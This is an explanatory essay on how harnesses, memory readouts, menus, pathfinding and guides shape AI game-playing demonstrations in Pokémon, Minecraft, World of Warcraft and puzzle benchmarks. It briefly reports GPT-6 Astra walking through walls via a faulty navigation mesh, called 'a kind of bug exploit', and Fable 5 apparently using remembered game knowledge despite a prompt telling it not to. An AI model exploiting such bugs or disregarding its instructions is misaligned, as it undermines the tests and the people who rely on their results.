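# What AI game-playing demonstrations show about real-world competence

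## The parts of a game-playing demonstration

A game-playing demonstration is a published run, or a few runs, in which an AI system plays a video game, usually through to the end. Companies and hobbyists release such runs to show progress, and people often read them as evidence of wider competence. They reason that an AI that can finish a long adventure game can probably also plan, recover from mistakes and stick to a goal in an office. In a recent example from Google DeepMind, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how a team of four copies of one model finished Minecraft, a game of mining, building and fighting, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers add that complex software engineering demands the same long-horizon coding and coordination.

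What people can learn about an AI when it finishes a game depends on what the system consists of and on what its makers did before the recording began.

### One turn of play

Take an invented game, Lantern Maze. The player walks through a dark maze of 400 squares, finds a key and carries it to a locked door. The screen shows only the squares next to the player. When an AI plays, one turn goes like this:

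1. The game draws a frame, a single still picture: a corridor, walls above and below, darkness beyond.
2. The harness, which is the software around the AI model, turns the frame into an observation, meaning whatever the model will actually receive. It may pass on the bare picture, or add the player's coordinates and a list of earlier moves.
3. The model answers, typically in text: the passage to the east is unexplored, so press right twice.
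4. The harness picks out the part of the answer that names a move and sends two button presses to the game. If the answer is garbled, the harness has to ask again or press nothing.
5. The harness logs the observation, the answer and the result, and the game draws its next frame.

Real systems vary this loop considerably. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models on old Atari console games, uses a very simple version. The harness supplies game instructions, some history, the current frame and a required answer format, and it handles the end of the run. *AtariBench* deliberately leaves out planners and extra tools so that every model plays through the same interface, but it notes that a stronger harness might raise the scores. In *VISTA* (2026), a single turn can include several exchanges, because the model may request to inspect part of the picture, read pixel values or consult its own notes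 before committing to a move. The harness only carries out these requests and reports errors.

The Minecraft agents played by writing short JavaScript programs, running them, and reading the text they returned, which could be position, health, inventory, or an error message. They received no images and pressed no keys. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, so a single program could include a long walk and a lot of digging. An open-source library called Mineflayer turned the programs' commands into actions in the game. It can walk a character to a point, dig, craft or attack, but it doesn't plan, so the agents had to decide what to do and in what order. The server kept every program with its output, recorded chat and deaths, and saved the world every five minutes.

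Strictly, the model is only the trained network that chooses what to do. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, identify it and stay fixed while it plays. Everything else belongs to the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, writes this as agent = model + harness and traces the formula's popularity to a series of engineering articles from early 2026. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that the harness therefore determines what the agent can perceive and how it can act, which matters for games.

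Harnesses differ in how closely they are tailored to a particular game. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) distinguishes parts that stay the same in every environment, such as a command line, a file system and automatic management of the model's context, from parts that a developer builds for one family of environments. A general harness contains only the first kind, while a game-specific harness contains code, facts or strategy written for its game.

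Game state means the variables the game stores, whether or not they appear on screen. In Lantern Maze these are the player's row and column, the position of the key, whether the player holds it, and the full map. A harness that reads the map from the game's memory gives the model information that no human player sees. The action interface is the set of moves open to the model. It might offer four buttons, or it might offer a command such as "go to the nearest unexplored junction", for which the harness finds the route and moves the player. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system close to the second kind, which reached the game's Hall of Fame by picking from a supplied list of choices.

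Three more terms describe how the weights were trained before the demonstration. Pretraining is the initial training of a language model on a very large body of text and other data, which might include a fan's guide to Lantern Maze. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower data, such as ten thousand recorded games of Lantern Maze. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system plays, earns a reward for reaching the door, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led there.

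### Where a win can come from

Suppose four teams each publish a video of an AI opening the door in Lantern Maze, and the videos match step for step. The first team's model had no prior exposure to the game and used general skill to get through, exploring and remembering dead ends. The second team had trained its network on a million rounds of the same maze. The third team's model reproduced a route from a walkthrough in its pretraining data. The fourth team's harness contained a route-finder, and the model did little more than confirm that the run should continue.

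The fifth team had a poor player but made many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that wins one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of producing at least one winning video in fifty attempts. Retries inside a run can have a similar effect. The Minecraft team died 605 times before it won, and the game returned the dead player to the world each time.

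Viewers can't separate the five parts by watching the video. It shows the screen and the moves, but not what input the model received, what it had already learned in training, or how many other recordings the team deleted. Whether the model finished is also a coarse measurement. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue in about 160,000, 283,000 and 477,000 frames of game time, against a human record of about 40,000. A test of only whether they reached the badge would score all three the same.

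Real systems combine these sources, sometimes within one decision. To find an underground stronghold, one Minecraft agent threw two of the game's magical eyes from different places, sampled their flight every 50 milliseconds, and computed where the two lines of flight crossed, which was 43 metres from the target room. Writing and running that calculation took general skill. The agent also needed to know that the eyes fly towards a stronghold. That knowledge of Minecraft most likely came from pretraining, since the instructions contained no strategy. Mineflayer supplied the eyes' coordinates, accurate to four decimal places.

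In Pokémon, too, a language model's knowledge of the game can come from both its weights and the harness. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) attributes language models' ability to play from a written description of a battle to the game's large presence on the web. One such player, PokéLLMon, also looked up facts in a Pokémon database that its developers had attached.

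A viewer who sees only the result of a demonstration can credit the model with its developers' work. But the developers' help doesn't necessarily explain the whole result. Epoch AI, a research group, tested how much help can do by giving models all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player of a card game could think of. The models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21 than in a basic set-up where they played ten times and took their own notes. They were still well below an expert human's 20.

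Help can improve an agent's score even when it adds no information. Rodionov compared a general agent with one whose harness organised its work for a particular family of puzzle games. The agent with the specialised harness scored higher, although the harness supplied no extra rules or solutions, only ways of using what the general agent already had. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a piece of help contributed, by removing it and running the system again.

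### Skill and the acquisition of skill

The theoretical basis for this caution predates language models that play games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and defines intelligence as the second. A score on a known task measures skill. Chollet argues that developers can raise that skill as much as they like, either by building their own knowledge of the task into the system (priors) or by training it on more of the task (experience). Neither method necessarily makes the system better at a new task.

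Skill that comes from priors is the easier case to understand. If an engineer solves Lantern Maze and writes the route down as a program, the engineer has shown intelligence, and the program is only a record of it. Chollet likens such programs to the ink and paper of a written proof.

To illustrate the role of experience, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar old one. The table can handle new situations only as well as its similarity rule allows, and more data does not improve that rule. But given unlimited data, it could play any video game. Lantern Maze would need at most 800 entries, two for each square, one for being there with the key and one for being there without it. With those entries the table would play perfectly, but it would fail if the walls moved.

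People misjudge game-playing systems because they infer general ability from skill at a game, an inference that works well for other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it through general abilities, which will also help with other tasks. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet therefore proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

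The developers' prior knowledge of the game also matters. Chollet calls a system's generalisation "developer-aware" when it handles situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. If the developers of a Lantern Maze player have studied the maze and built a route-finder for it, the maze is not new to the system as a whole, even if it is new to the model.

In Chollet's formal scheme, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", a fixed program that then plays the game. A network trained on one game fits this scheme well, because the training procedure is the intelligent system and the video shows only the skill program. A language model with a notebook fits less well, because it can pick up skill during the run while its weights stay fixed. The log of the Minecraft run records one case of such learning. Nineteen minutes in, an agent warned the others about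 a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four agents later used a helper function with the fix, in 655 programs in total. In other cases, it is less clear whether the agents learned anything. An agent pointed out only after about 21 hours that crystals on top of the pillars kept healing the dragon, which any guide to Minecraft mentions. It could have discovered this during the run or recalled it very late.

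*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet's definition has it, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a company that wants a Dota 2 opponent for its customers does not need to know whether the system is intelligent.

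Chollet concluded that the deep learning of 2019 generalised only locally, but applying that conclusion to today's models needs more care. The model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games descended from Chollet's benchmark. Willison (2026) notes that the set was released only in March. The argument about what a score on a familiar game can show does not depend on Chollet's conclusion.

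### From Atari to Minecraft

The early demonstrations came from networks trained on the game they played. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a network that learned to control Atari games from raw pixels. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes a 2015 successor tested on 49 games and a 2020 system that succeeded on 57. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero played Go in 2016 and 2017, and the company then turned to StarCraft. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the team of players OpenAI built for the battle game Dota 2. The team had played the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top humans. A later system of this type, Dreamer, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. Scientific American reported that this took around nine days of continuous play, and that the computer scientist Jeff Clune named killing the Ender Dragon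 as an even bigger target.

In 2025 the players were chat models, which weren't built for games. Viewers on the streaming site Twitch could watch Google's Gemini play Pokémon Blue and Anthropic's Claude play Pokémon Red. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the games researcher Julian Togelius said the first difficulty for such a model is working out what the pixels mean.

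By the autumn of 2026, general models were finishing commercial 3D games. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal using a hobbyist's set-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. In October, the team of Gemini agents killed Clune's dragon in Minecraft. Commenting on another DeepMind system in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius called playing in real time from visual input only "hard mode". Neither run met that condition, because Portal was paused while Astra studied screenshots and a readout of the character's position, and the Minecraft agents worked entirely from text.

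## Game state supplied by the harness

Many game-playing demonstrations, such as the Portal and Minecraft runs, rely on software that gives the model its character's position. Playing from a list of coordinates mostly tests how well the model makes decisions, while playing from pictures also tests how well it sees.

### From memory to text

Most Pokémon demonstrations run on an emulator, a program that imitates an old console on a modern computer. A Game Boy game keeps its current state in the console's working memory (RAM), a long row of numbered bytes that each hold a value from 0 to 255. On an emulator this memory is ordinary data, and a harness can read it:

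1. The harness takes a screenshot and copies the bytes at addresses whose meaning the developer knows. One byte holds the player's column, another the row, another the number of the current map.
2. It decodes the values. A table turns the map number into a name such as "Pallet Town". Larger numbers take two bytes, so a creature with 300 health points has a 1 and a 44 in memory, because 1 × 256 + 44 = 300.
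3. It works out where the player can walk, by comparing the tiles on the screen with the game's own list of walkable tiles. Any tile missing from that list blocks movement.
4. It writes all this out as text, paints it onto the screenshot as coloured squares and labels, or does both.
5. It sends the result to the model.

David Hershey of Anthropic, who created the Twitch stream Claude Plays Pokémon, published a starter harness that follows this plan. It reads the player's money, badges, coordinates and team from the game's memory and supplies them to the model. It does the same with dialogue, so the model doesn't need to read it off the screen. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), written by a hobbyist, examines nine of the better-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and another never sent it the screenshot.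 Some developers claimed their model saw only the screen, like a human, while their harness pasted coordinates from memory into every prompt.

### One room, as pixels and as text

Pokémon Red opens in the hero's bedroom, a small, coarsely pixelated room with a bed at the lower left, a plant at the lower right and a staircase in the far right corner. For *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous hobbyist tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on this scene in almost identical harnesses. The models usually headed straight for the bed or the plant as if the stairs were there. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the stairs more or less by accident.

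A harness that also reads the room's exits from memory could describe the same scene like this (the readout is an illustration):

```
Place: hero's bedroom, upper floor
You are at: column 3, row 6
Stairs down: column 7, row 1
Walkable next to you: up, left, right
Team: none
```

With this text, the model no longer has to find its own character, tell a staircase from a bed or judge which squares are floor. The stairs are four columns to the right and five rows up, and the model only has to get there around the furniture. Later in the game, the last line would give each team member's health as a number, which a human player reads off the screen.

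The harness in *Research Notes* supplied only part of the game state. It gave the place name and coordinates, and coloured the screenshot red where the player could not walk, cyan where the player could, and maroon where another character stood. It did not label the stairs, and the models kept missing them. Without the colours, the models did worse and spent much of their time trying to walk through walls.

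Facts supplied by the harness did not always help. The models reasoned that the place-name tag must be wrong until the hobbyist added a stern warning to the prompt that it came directly from the game's memory. The hobbyist replaced the screenshot with a map of the walkable squares, also taken from the game's memory, but hardly any model could turn it into a usable map of the area. This was a failure of spatial reasoning, since the models had the correct squares.

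### The Pokémon runs of 2025 and 2026

Hershey told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. Later streams used Google's and OpenAI's models, each with its own harness.

| Model and game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, 2025 | Screenshots, text from memory, a tool that walks to a chosen square on screen | Neared the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
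| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, May 2025 | Labelled screenshots, a text minimap, walkable tiles from memory, a route-finding helper | Finished in 106,505 steps and 813 hours |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal, 2025 | A fairly small harness with a minimap | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red, 2025–26 | Screenshots with walkable squares marked and short labels on people and items | Reached Victory Road, the last cave |
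| Claude Opus 4.6, Red, 2026 | Broadly the same | Reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stuck for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, May 2026 | The same, plus a zoom tool and stored screenshots | Finished |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played different games, of which Crystal is the longer, and their harnesses gave them different help. The figures in the table therefore don't support the conclusion that GPT-5.1 is about eleven times as efficient as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's harness read directly from memory which tiles the player could walk on, as Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameBoyWorlds*, a study of models playing Game Boy games. Gemini's route-finder could take the player halfway across a map in one go, while Claude's tool reached only squares that were already on screen.

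The size of a step also varies between harnesses, from a single button press in one to a whole walk in another. The harness for Opus 4.7 let the model queue longer sequences of presses in one turn than earlier Claude models could, which lowered its step count. One viewer who had plotted the raw data guessed that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Hours are no better as a measure, because they also depend on how quickly the company's servers respond and how much walking the tools do. Published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Blue include both 813 hours and 406 hours.

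A single obstacle can also account for most of a run's steps. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an essay that Julian Bradshaw edited for a friend who had followed the stream, gives step counts for Opus 4.5. The model took 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co., about 50,000 to get through it, 8,000 for the next feared obstacle and 112,000 in a mansion full of switches. The two buildings took up more than four fifths of the total of about 199,000 steps. With one run per model, a lucky turn in either building would have changed that total greatly.

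The developers were open about much of this. Joel Z, the independent engineer behind the Gemini stream, adjusted his harness during the run and rejected the idea that his stream showed Gemini to be better than Claude. *Research Notes*, written by a hobbyist, proposes that a fair harness may work around what a model was not built for, such as long-term memory or good vision, but should leave most of the reasoning and decisions to the model. Reading tiles from the game's memory is fair by that standard, but it still helps the model see, so claims about a model's vision must exclude such runs.

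*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that the Claude stream was the best test of underlying progress because rival harnesses gave significantly more help. The argument is reasonable for comparisons between Claude models over time, although the Claude harness also changed fairly often.

### How Claude finished Pokémon Red

Opus 4.7 finished Pokemon in May 2026, a year after Gemini. The two Claude models before it, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, they could not see the switches, but Opus 4.7 could. It also walked around opponents who would have started a fight, which earlier Claude models had not managed.

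Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement describes better vision for high-resolution images, with a limit of about 3.75 million pixels, more than three times the previous one. A Game Boy screen has only about 23,000 pixels (160 × 144), so the higher limit by itself can hardly explain why the model now saw the switches. More general improvements in vision probably account for it.

In the comments on the essay, one viewer disputed that sight was the problem. The viewer recalled that Opus 4.6 had noticed the switch as an odd-looking tile and had sometimes suspected what it was, but usually dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. A child looking for a place to push a boulder would try the one walkable tile that looks different. On this account, the model failed mainly in reasoning and strategy, and partly in remembering what items looked like. Opus 4.5 had shown something similar in Silph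 Co., where it needed a key card that lay on the floor. The harness marked the spot with a small text label, but the model passed it by for weeks because it had decided that items on the ground were worthless.

The harness now gave the model more help in some ways and less in others. Hershey had added the zoom tool and a tool for storing screenshots, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, and the essay's writer doubts that the stored screenshots were decisive. Opus 4.7 could also press the confirm button several times in one step during menus and dialogue. Another viewer thought this mattered more than the zoom tool, because running from random battles now used less of the model's limited context. Hershey had by then removed hints about the graphics, some general advice, and a second copy of Claude that used to criticise the first.

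Luck also played a part. Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that gets the player out of a cave but resets its puzzles. Earlier Claude models had repeatedly lost progress by using Dig when they were confused.

Nobody ran the older models in the new harness, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from the model. The essay's writer, who followed several of these models, sees no big leap in intelligence from 4.6 to 4.7, only small improvements that finally added up to a win. But the help from the harness does not fully explain the win. About two months earlier, a Gemini model had finished Pokémon Blue in a harness comparable to Claude's, without the minimap or the precomputed tile data, though it could still write its own route-finding programs.

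### World of Warcraft without a screen

An online game keeps its state on a server, which sends each player's program messages when, for example, a creature moves, an attack lands or a quest changes. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra played World of Warcraft using these messages, without receiving any images. Downing (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that the model cleared the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying.

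*GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes how GPT-6 Astra was set up to play World of Warcraft. An open-source project called agent-wow connected the model to a private server running AzerothCore, software that recreates the game's 2010 version. The model chose 28 types of server message to listen to, and a Python script used them to continually update a record of the game world in memory. Where a human player would see a boar running up, the model received its coordinates, heading, speed and health.

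For the quests, the model read the server's database files, which list what each quest requires, which quests come before it and where the relevant characters stand. For routes, it wrote a C++ program that loaded the server's navigation mesh, a map of the ground a character can walk on, and computed a path between two points. 林 (2026) adds in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* that the model had noticed its toolkit lacked a route-finder.

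The model built agent-wow's software for turning memory into text, whereas developers had built most of that software for the Pokémon streams. Agent-wow contains no logic for fighting, finding routes or accepting quests, and the developer started the process with one prompt. The software that read the game state was part of the harness, but writing it was a strong achievement by the model.

The developer gave Astra access to the quest database and the navigation mesh, which are open on a private server, and compared reading them to a human player spending hours on Wowhead, a popular guide site. That comparison is fair for the quests. The run shows that Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar stream of data, write working tools and plan with them. It learned new skills from a trainer before entering the last cave and combined two quests there into one trip, although the prompt suggested neither.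 But the run did not test vision, and it tested exploration very little, since the files gave the locations in advance. As 克雷西 also notes, monsters in a starting zone are not hard to beat.

A readout can also be wrong. In a few places, the navigation mesh marked ground as walkable where there should have been a wall, and the game didn't block movement there, so Astra walked through. The developer called this a kind of bug exploit, but the model received only the mesh, which didn't indicate that a wall belonged there.

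### Harness effect and model effect

To put a number on what a readout contributes, let S(m, h) be the average score of model m in harness h, and S(m, 0) its score in the barest loop that still lets it play. Two differences are then worth separating:

- The harness effect is S(m, h) − S(m, 0), the gain of one model from the harness.
- The model effect is S(m₂, h) − S(m₁, h), the gap between two models in the same harness.

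The Pokémon streams don't show the effects of the model and the harness separately, because the two changed together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on four puzzle games in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*. They tested 13 models, ten of them with and without the harness. Most models played each game three times in each condition, but o1 and o3 played only once because of the cost. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the method is still useful.

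Their harness had two modules that the researchers could switch off separately. The perception module read the layout from the game's program and wrote it as a table, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". In some modes it also gave the model a picture with grid lines and coordinates. The memory module kept the latest states and moves and prompted the model to reflect on its last move. The paper calls the harness general. The memory module could work unchanged in many games, but the perception module needs a connection to each game's internals to read the layout.

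In Candy Crush, the harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 357.7 points, from 126.3 to 484.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 239.0, from 177.3 to 416.3. Claude led Gemini by 67.7 points with the harness but trailed by 51.0 without it. The 51.0-point gap may be due to chance, since there were only three runs each and scores without the harness varied by about 65 points. Still, a model ranking from one harness may not hold in another.

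The harness added an average of 217.5 points across the ten models in Candy Crush, 17.8 in 2048, 5.6 in Tetris and about 2.0 in the box-pushing game Sokoban. All four gains were statistically significant at the 5% level, though those in 2048 and Tetris only narrowly met that threshold. The table shows average scores for a few of the models with each module on its own.

| Game and model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
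|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tetris, o4-mini | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Candy Crush, o4-mini | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 |

In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, all of o4-mini's gain came from the supplied layout. The same layout did not help GPT-4o, which scored zero in every condition. The harness therefore let a model use planning ability it already had, rather than solving the puzzles for it. GPT-4o apparently could not plan well enough to benefit.

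In the game 2048, GPT-4o benefited from the memory module but hardly at all from perception. Memory raised its score from well below that of random play (100.4) to only slightly above it, probably because the model stopped repeating invalid moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored above that level without the harness, and adding the harness did not improve its score.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that using both modules produces the strongest gains. In Candy Crush, o4-mini's score fell with perception alone but more than quadrupled with both modules. In Tetris, however, o4-mini did better with perception alone than with both, though the difference is uncertain because there were only three runs.

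A module's contribution thus depends on the model, the game and the other modules, so subtracting a standard amount for the harness from a demonstration's score doesn't reliably show what the model would score unaided. The average harness effect in Sokoban was about 2 points. Subtracting that from o3's score of 8.0 with the harness gives 6.0, but o3 scored only 2.0 without it.

LMGame-Bench, a benchmark from an overlapping team presented at ICLR 2026, continues this work. Zhang and colleagues describe it as measuring success rates, action efficiency and the quality of whole sequences of play. Those measures could help show whether a harness makes a model choose better moves or only lets it finish.

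Harnesses still affect the scores of stronger models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7%, at a higher cost, in one that carried forward only the notes it saved. The 37-point difference comes from memory. Both runs used a harness, so the difference doesn't measure how Astra would do without one.

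### Pixels and buttons only

Ashok and colleagues removed the readout altogether. In the first part of their benchmark, the model receives raw frames from ten Game Boy games and chooses one of seven buttons to press. Each of the 500 tasks is short. For "Activate the switch using a bomb", the model has to find the switch on the screen, plan a path to it, plant the bomb on the right square and get out of the way. The agent still has a harness, in which one copy of the model sets subgoals and checks the work while another presses the buttons. The harness's prompts contain nothing about any particular game.

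The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks, but results varied widely between games. GPT-5 mini completed 84% of the tasks in Bomberman Pocket, while no model completed more than 22% in the harder of the two Deja Vu detective games. The models did fairly well with static menus and badly at walking up to an object and using it. They failed most consistently at seeing exactly where things were on the screen, lining the character up with them and acting in time. Giving the models coordinates would remove much of this difficulty.

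Practice did not make up for the missing readout. The researchers let the open model Gemma 4 31B gather its own experience in one training game from each series. Rehearsing tasks that it had set and graded itself lowered its success rate from 40.7% to 22.6%, possibly because it misjudged its own attempts. Writing guides based on surprising moments of play raised the rate only from 40.7% to 41.5%.

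The second part of the benchmark asks an agent to finish two fan-made Pokémon games. The researchers gave it tools for mapping and perception but no access to the game's memory. In Pokémon Red, which they used for comparison, the same agent chose its first creature, won a battle and reached the next city within 100 rounds. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, it never left the starting town. Since the tools were the same, the difference probably comes from the model's prior knowledge. The model could reproduce nearly all the steps for finishing the official games but fewer than 30% of those for the fan-made ones.

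Ashok and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the finished Pokémon runs to harnesses that read the game's memory. They also conclude that without such help even frontier models cannot play through a game like Pokémon. Their evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is too strong. The proprietary models they tested were the smaller, cheaper members of their families. According to Anthropic's launch page, a larger model, Claude Fable 5, had already finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game state.

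Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts, so the hobbyist in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* built a harness to match Anthropic's description. Each turn, it sent the model one screenshot and the model's own notes, and it stopped the run if the input contained anything else. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. It played a Chinese translation of the game, which kept running while the model was thinking. The hobbyist believes that finishing the game from there depends only on budget. One badge is weak evidence for that, because Opus 4.5 needed more steps for a single building than for everything before it.

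The replication is strong evidence that Fable 5 can see and act well enough to play without a readout of the game state, but it does not show that everything the model used came from the screen. The prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, yet 141 turns before it received a parcel in the game, the model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect.

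## Decisions made by the harness

A harness that gives the model the locations of objects in a game can also decide what to do about them. In Lantern Maze, the invented game with the key and the locked door, a harness could prompt the model only with "Fetch the key now?" and control all the walking.

### How code takes over a choice

The simplest method is a menu, in which the developer's code lists only the actions that make sense at that moment. A Game Boy has eight buttons, and at most moments few of them are useful. With a menu, the model can no longer walk into a wall or open the wrong screen. The menu also shortens the task. A walk of 20 squares, with four directions at each, allows about 1.1 trillion sequences of presses (4²⁰), while "go to the shop" is a single choice.

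The harness then has to turn "go to the shop" into steps, usually with a pathfinding algorithm. The standard one, A* (pronounced "A star"), needs a map of the walkable squares, a start and a goal. It gives every square it considers a score:

f = g + h

g is the number of steps from the start to that square, and h is an estimate of the steps still to go, such as the remaining columns plus the remaining rows. A* always continues from the square with the lowest f, which is g + h. In the hero's bedroom in Pokémon Red, the stairs are four columns to the right and five rows up, so h begins at 9. A step up or right gives 1 + 8 = 9, and a step left gives 1 + 10 = 11. A* searches up and right first, and searches left only if the furniture makes the other routes longer. It returns a shortest route as long as h never exceeds the true distance. But A* can't choose the goal or explore a place it has no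 map of.

When a harness includes a walkthrough, the model doesn't have to choose its own goals. Someone who knows the game lists the steps in order, and the harness shows the model the next one. This removes much of the difficulty of Pokémon, because players otherwise have to work out from conversations in the game which town to visit or object to find next.

A harness can estimate the damage each move would do in a battle. In the first Pokémon games, a move of power P, used by a creature of level L with attack A against a target with defence D, does roughly (2L/5 + 2) × P × (A/D) ÷ 50 + 2 points of damage, before adjustments for type and chance. At level 20, with a power of 40 and equal attack and defence, the move does about 10 points, or 20 if the opponent's type is weak to it. If the harness prints these numbers beside the moves, the model often only has to pick the largest.

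Other code responds when play goes wrong. It might count how often the model has tried the same thing without effect, then warn the model or remove the option from the menu. Models have had trouble noticing this kind of repetition themselves, as Claude's weeks in the Silph Co. building showed. An emulator can also save the whole game at any moment, so a harness can save before a dangerous fight and reload after a loss. The model then needs to win that fight only once in many tries. If the harness also decides when to reload, the model doesn't have to judge whether the position is lost.

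Pausing the game while the model decides leaves the choice to the model but removes the penalty for deciding slowly. This matters little in Pokémon, where battles wait for the player anyway, and a great deal in games where enemies keep attacking.

A list of a harness's features can overstate how much the harness helps, because a model may ignore optional tools. *Research Notes*, written by a hobbyist, describes switching on a navigation tool that Claude 3.7 then almost never used. Researchers can also have good reasons to let code carry out decisions. In *From Winning to Understanding*, a benchmark built on the strategy game Red Alert, models give only occasional high-level orders, and code executes them the same way for every model. This makes the comparison of strategies fairer, but it doesn't show whether the models could have carried out the orders themselves.

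### Jev's run through Pokémon Red

Jev's run of Pokémon Red in September 2026 combined several of these mechanisms. Jev is a decision model from the company TypeSafe that receives a description of a situation and a list of options, then picks one. Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* provides the source code and a video of the whole game, with Jev's odds shown for every decision.

When Jev had to choose single button presses, it never left the first town. With the game state, a menu, A* pathfinding and a guide, it finished the game in 37 hours and 40 minutes. It made about 16,150 decisions, one every 8.4 seconds on average.

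| Job | Done by |
|---|---|
| Reading the game state | Code |
| Knowing where the story goes next | The guide |
| Listing the available options | Code |
| Choosing one of them | Jev |
| Finding the route and pressing the buttons | Code, using A* for routes |
| Getting past dead ends during development | Coaching by Claude Opus 5 |

The finished run doesn't show what the last row describes. Downing reported that Claude Opus 5, a much more general model, coached Jev through its dead ends. Some of the problem-solving that a viewer might credit to Jev therefore came from Claude Opus 5 before the final run started.

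Mathiesen acknowledges that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. This statement leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. The failed attempt with single buttons still supports the statement, at least in showing that Jev needed a lot of help.

The two set-ups show that the harness was necessary, but they don't show how much Jev contributed. Running the same harness with a program that picks from the menu at random would help measure that. Such a program might finish the game, because a Pokémon player who loses a battle can usually train and try again. If it did finish, only more slowly, Jev's contribution would be the time it saved.

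The headline on Downing's article contrasts Jev with chatbots that had stalled for months. That comparison is unfair to the chatbots, because the Claude models on Hershey's stream had to work out their own way through the story.

A poker test gives some idea of how Jev chooses when the menu leaves more of the decision to it. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave Jev a description of a hand and a list of possible bets. Code calculated the odds in advance, so Jev didn't have to do arithmetic. Jev held a straight, and the information from the harness included the fact that the opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet its remaining 89.5 units into a pot of 22.5. The test covers one position and was published by a sceptic, and it can't show how well Jev chose in Pokémon. But it does show that finishing a game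 by choosing from a menu is poor evidence of sound choices from other menus, even when the harness supplies all the relevant facts.

### Game-specific and general harnesses

Jev's harness is specific to one game. The A* algorithm works on any map, but the guide and the code that builds the menu would be useless in another game.

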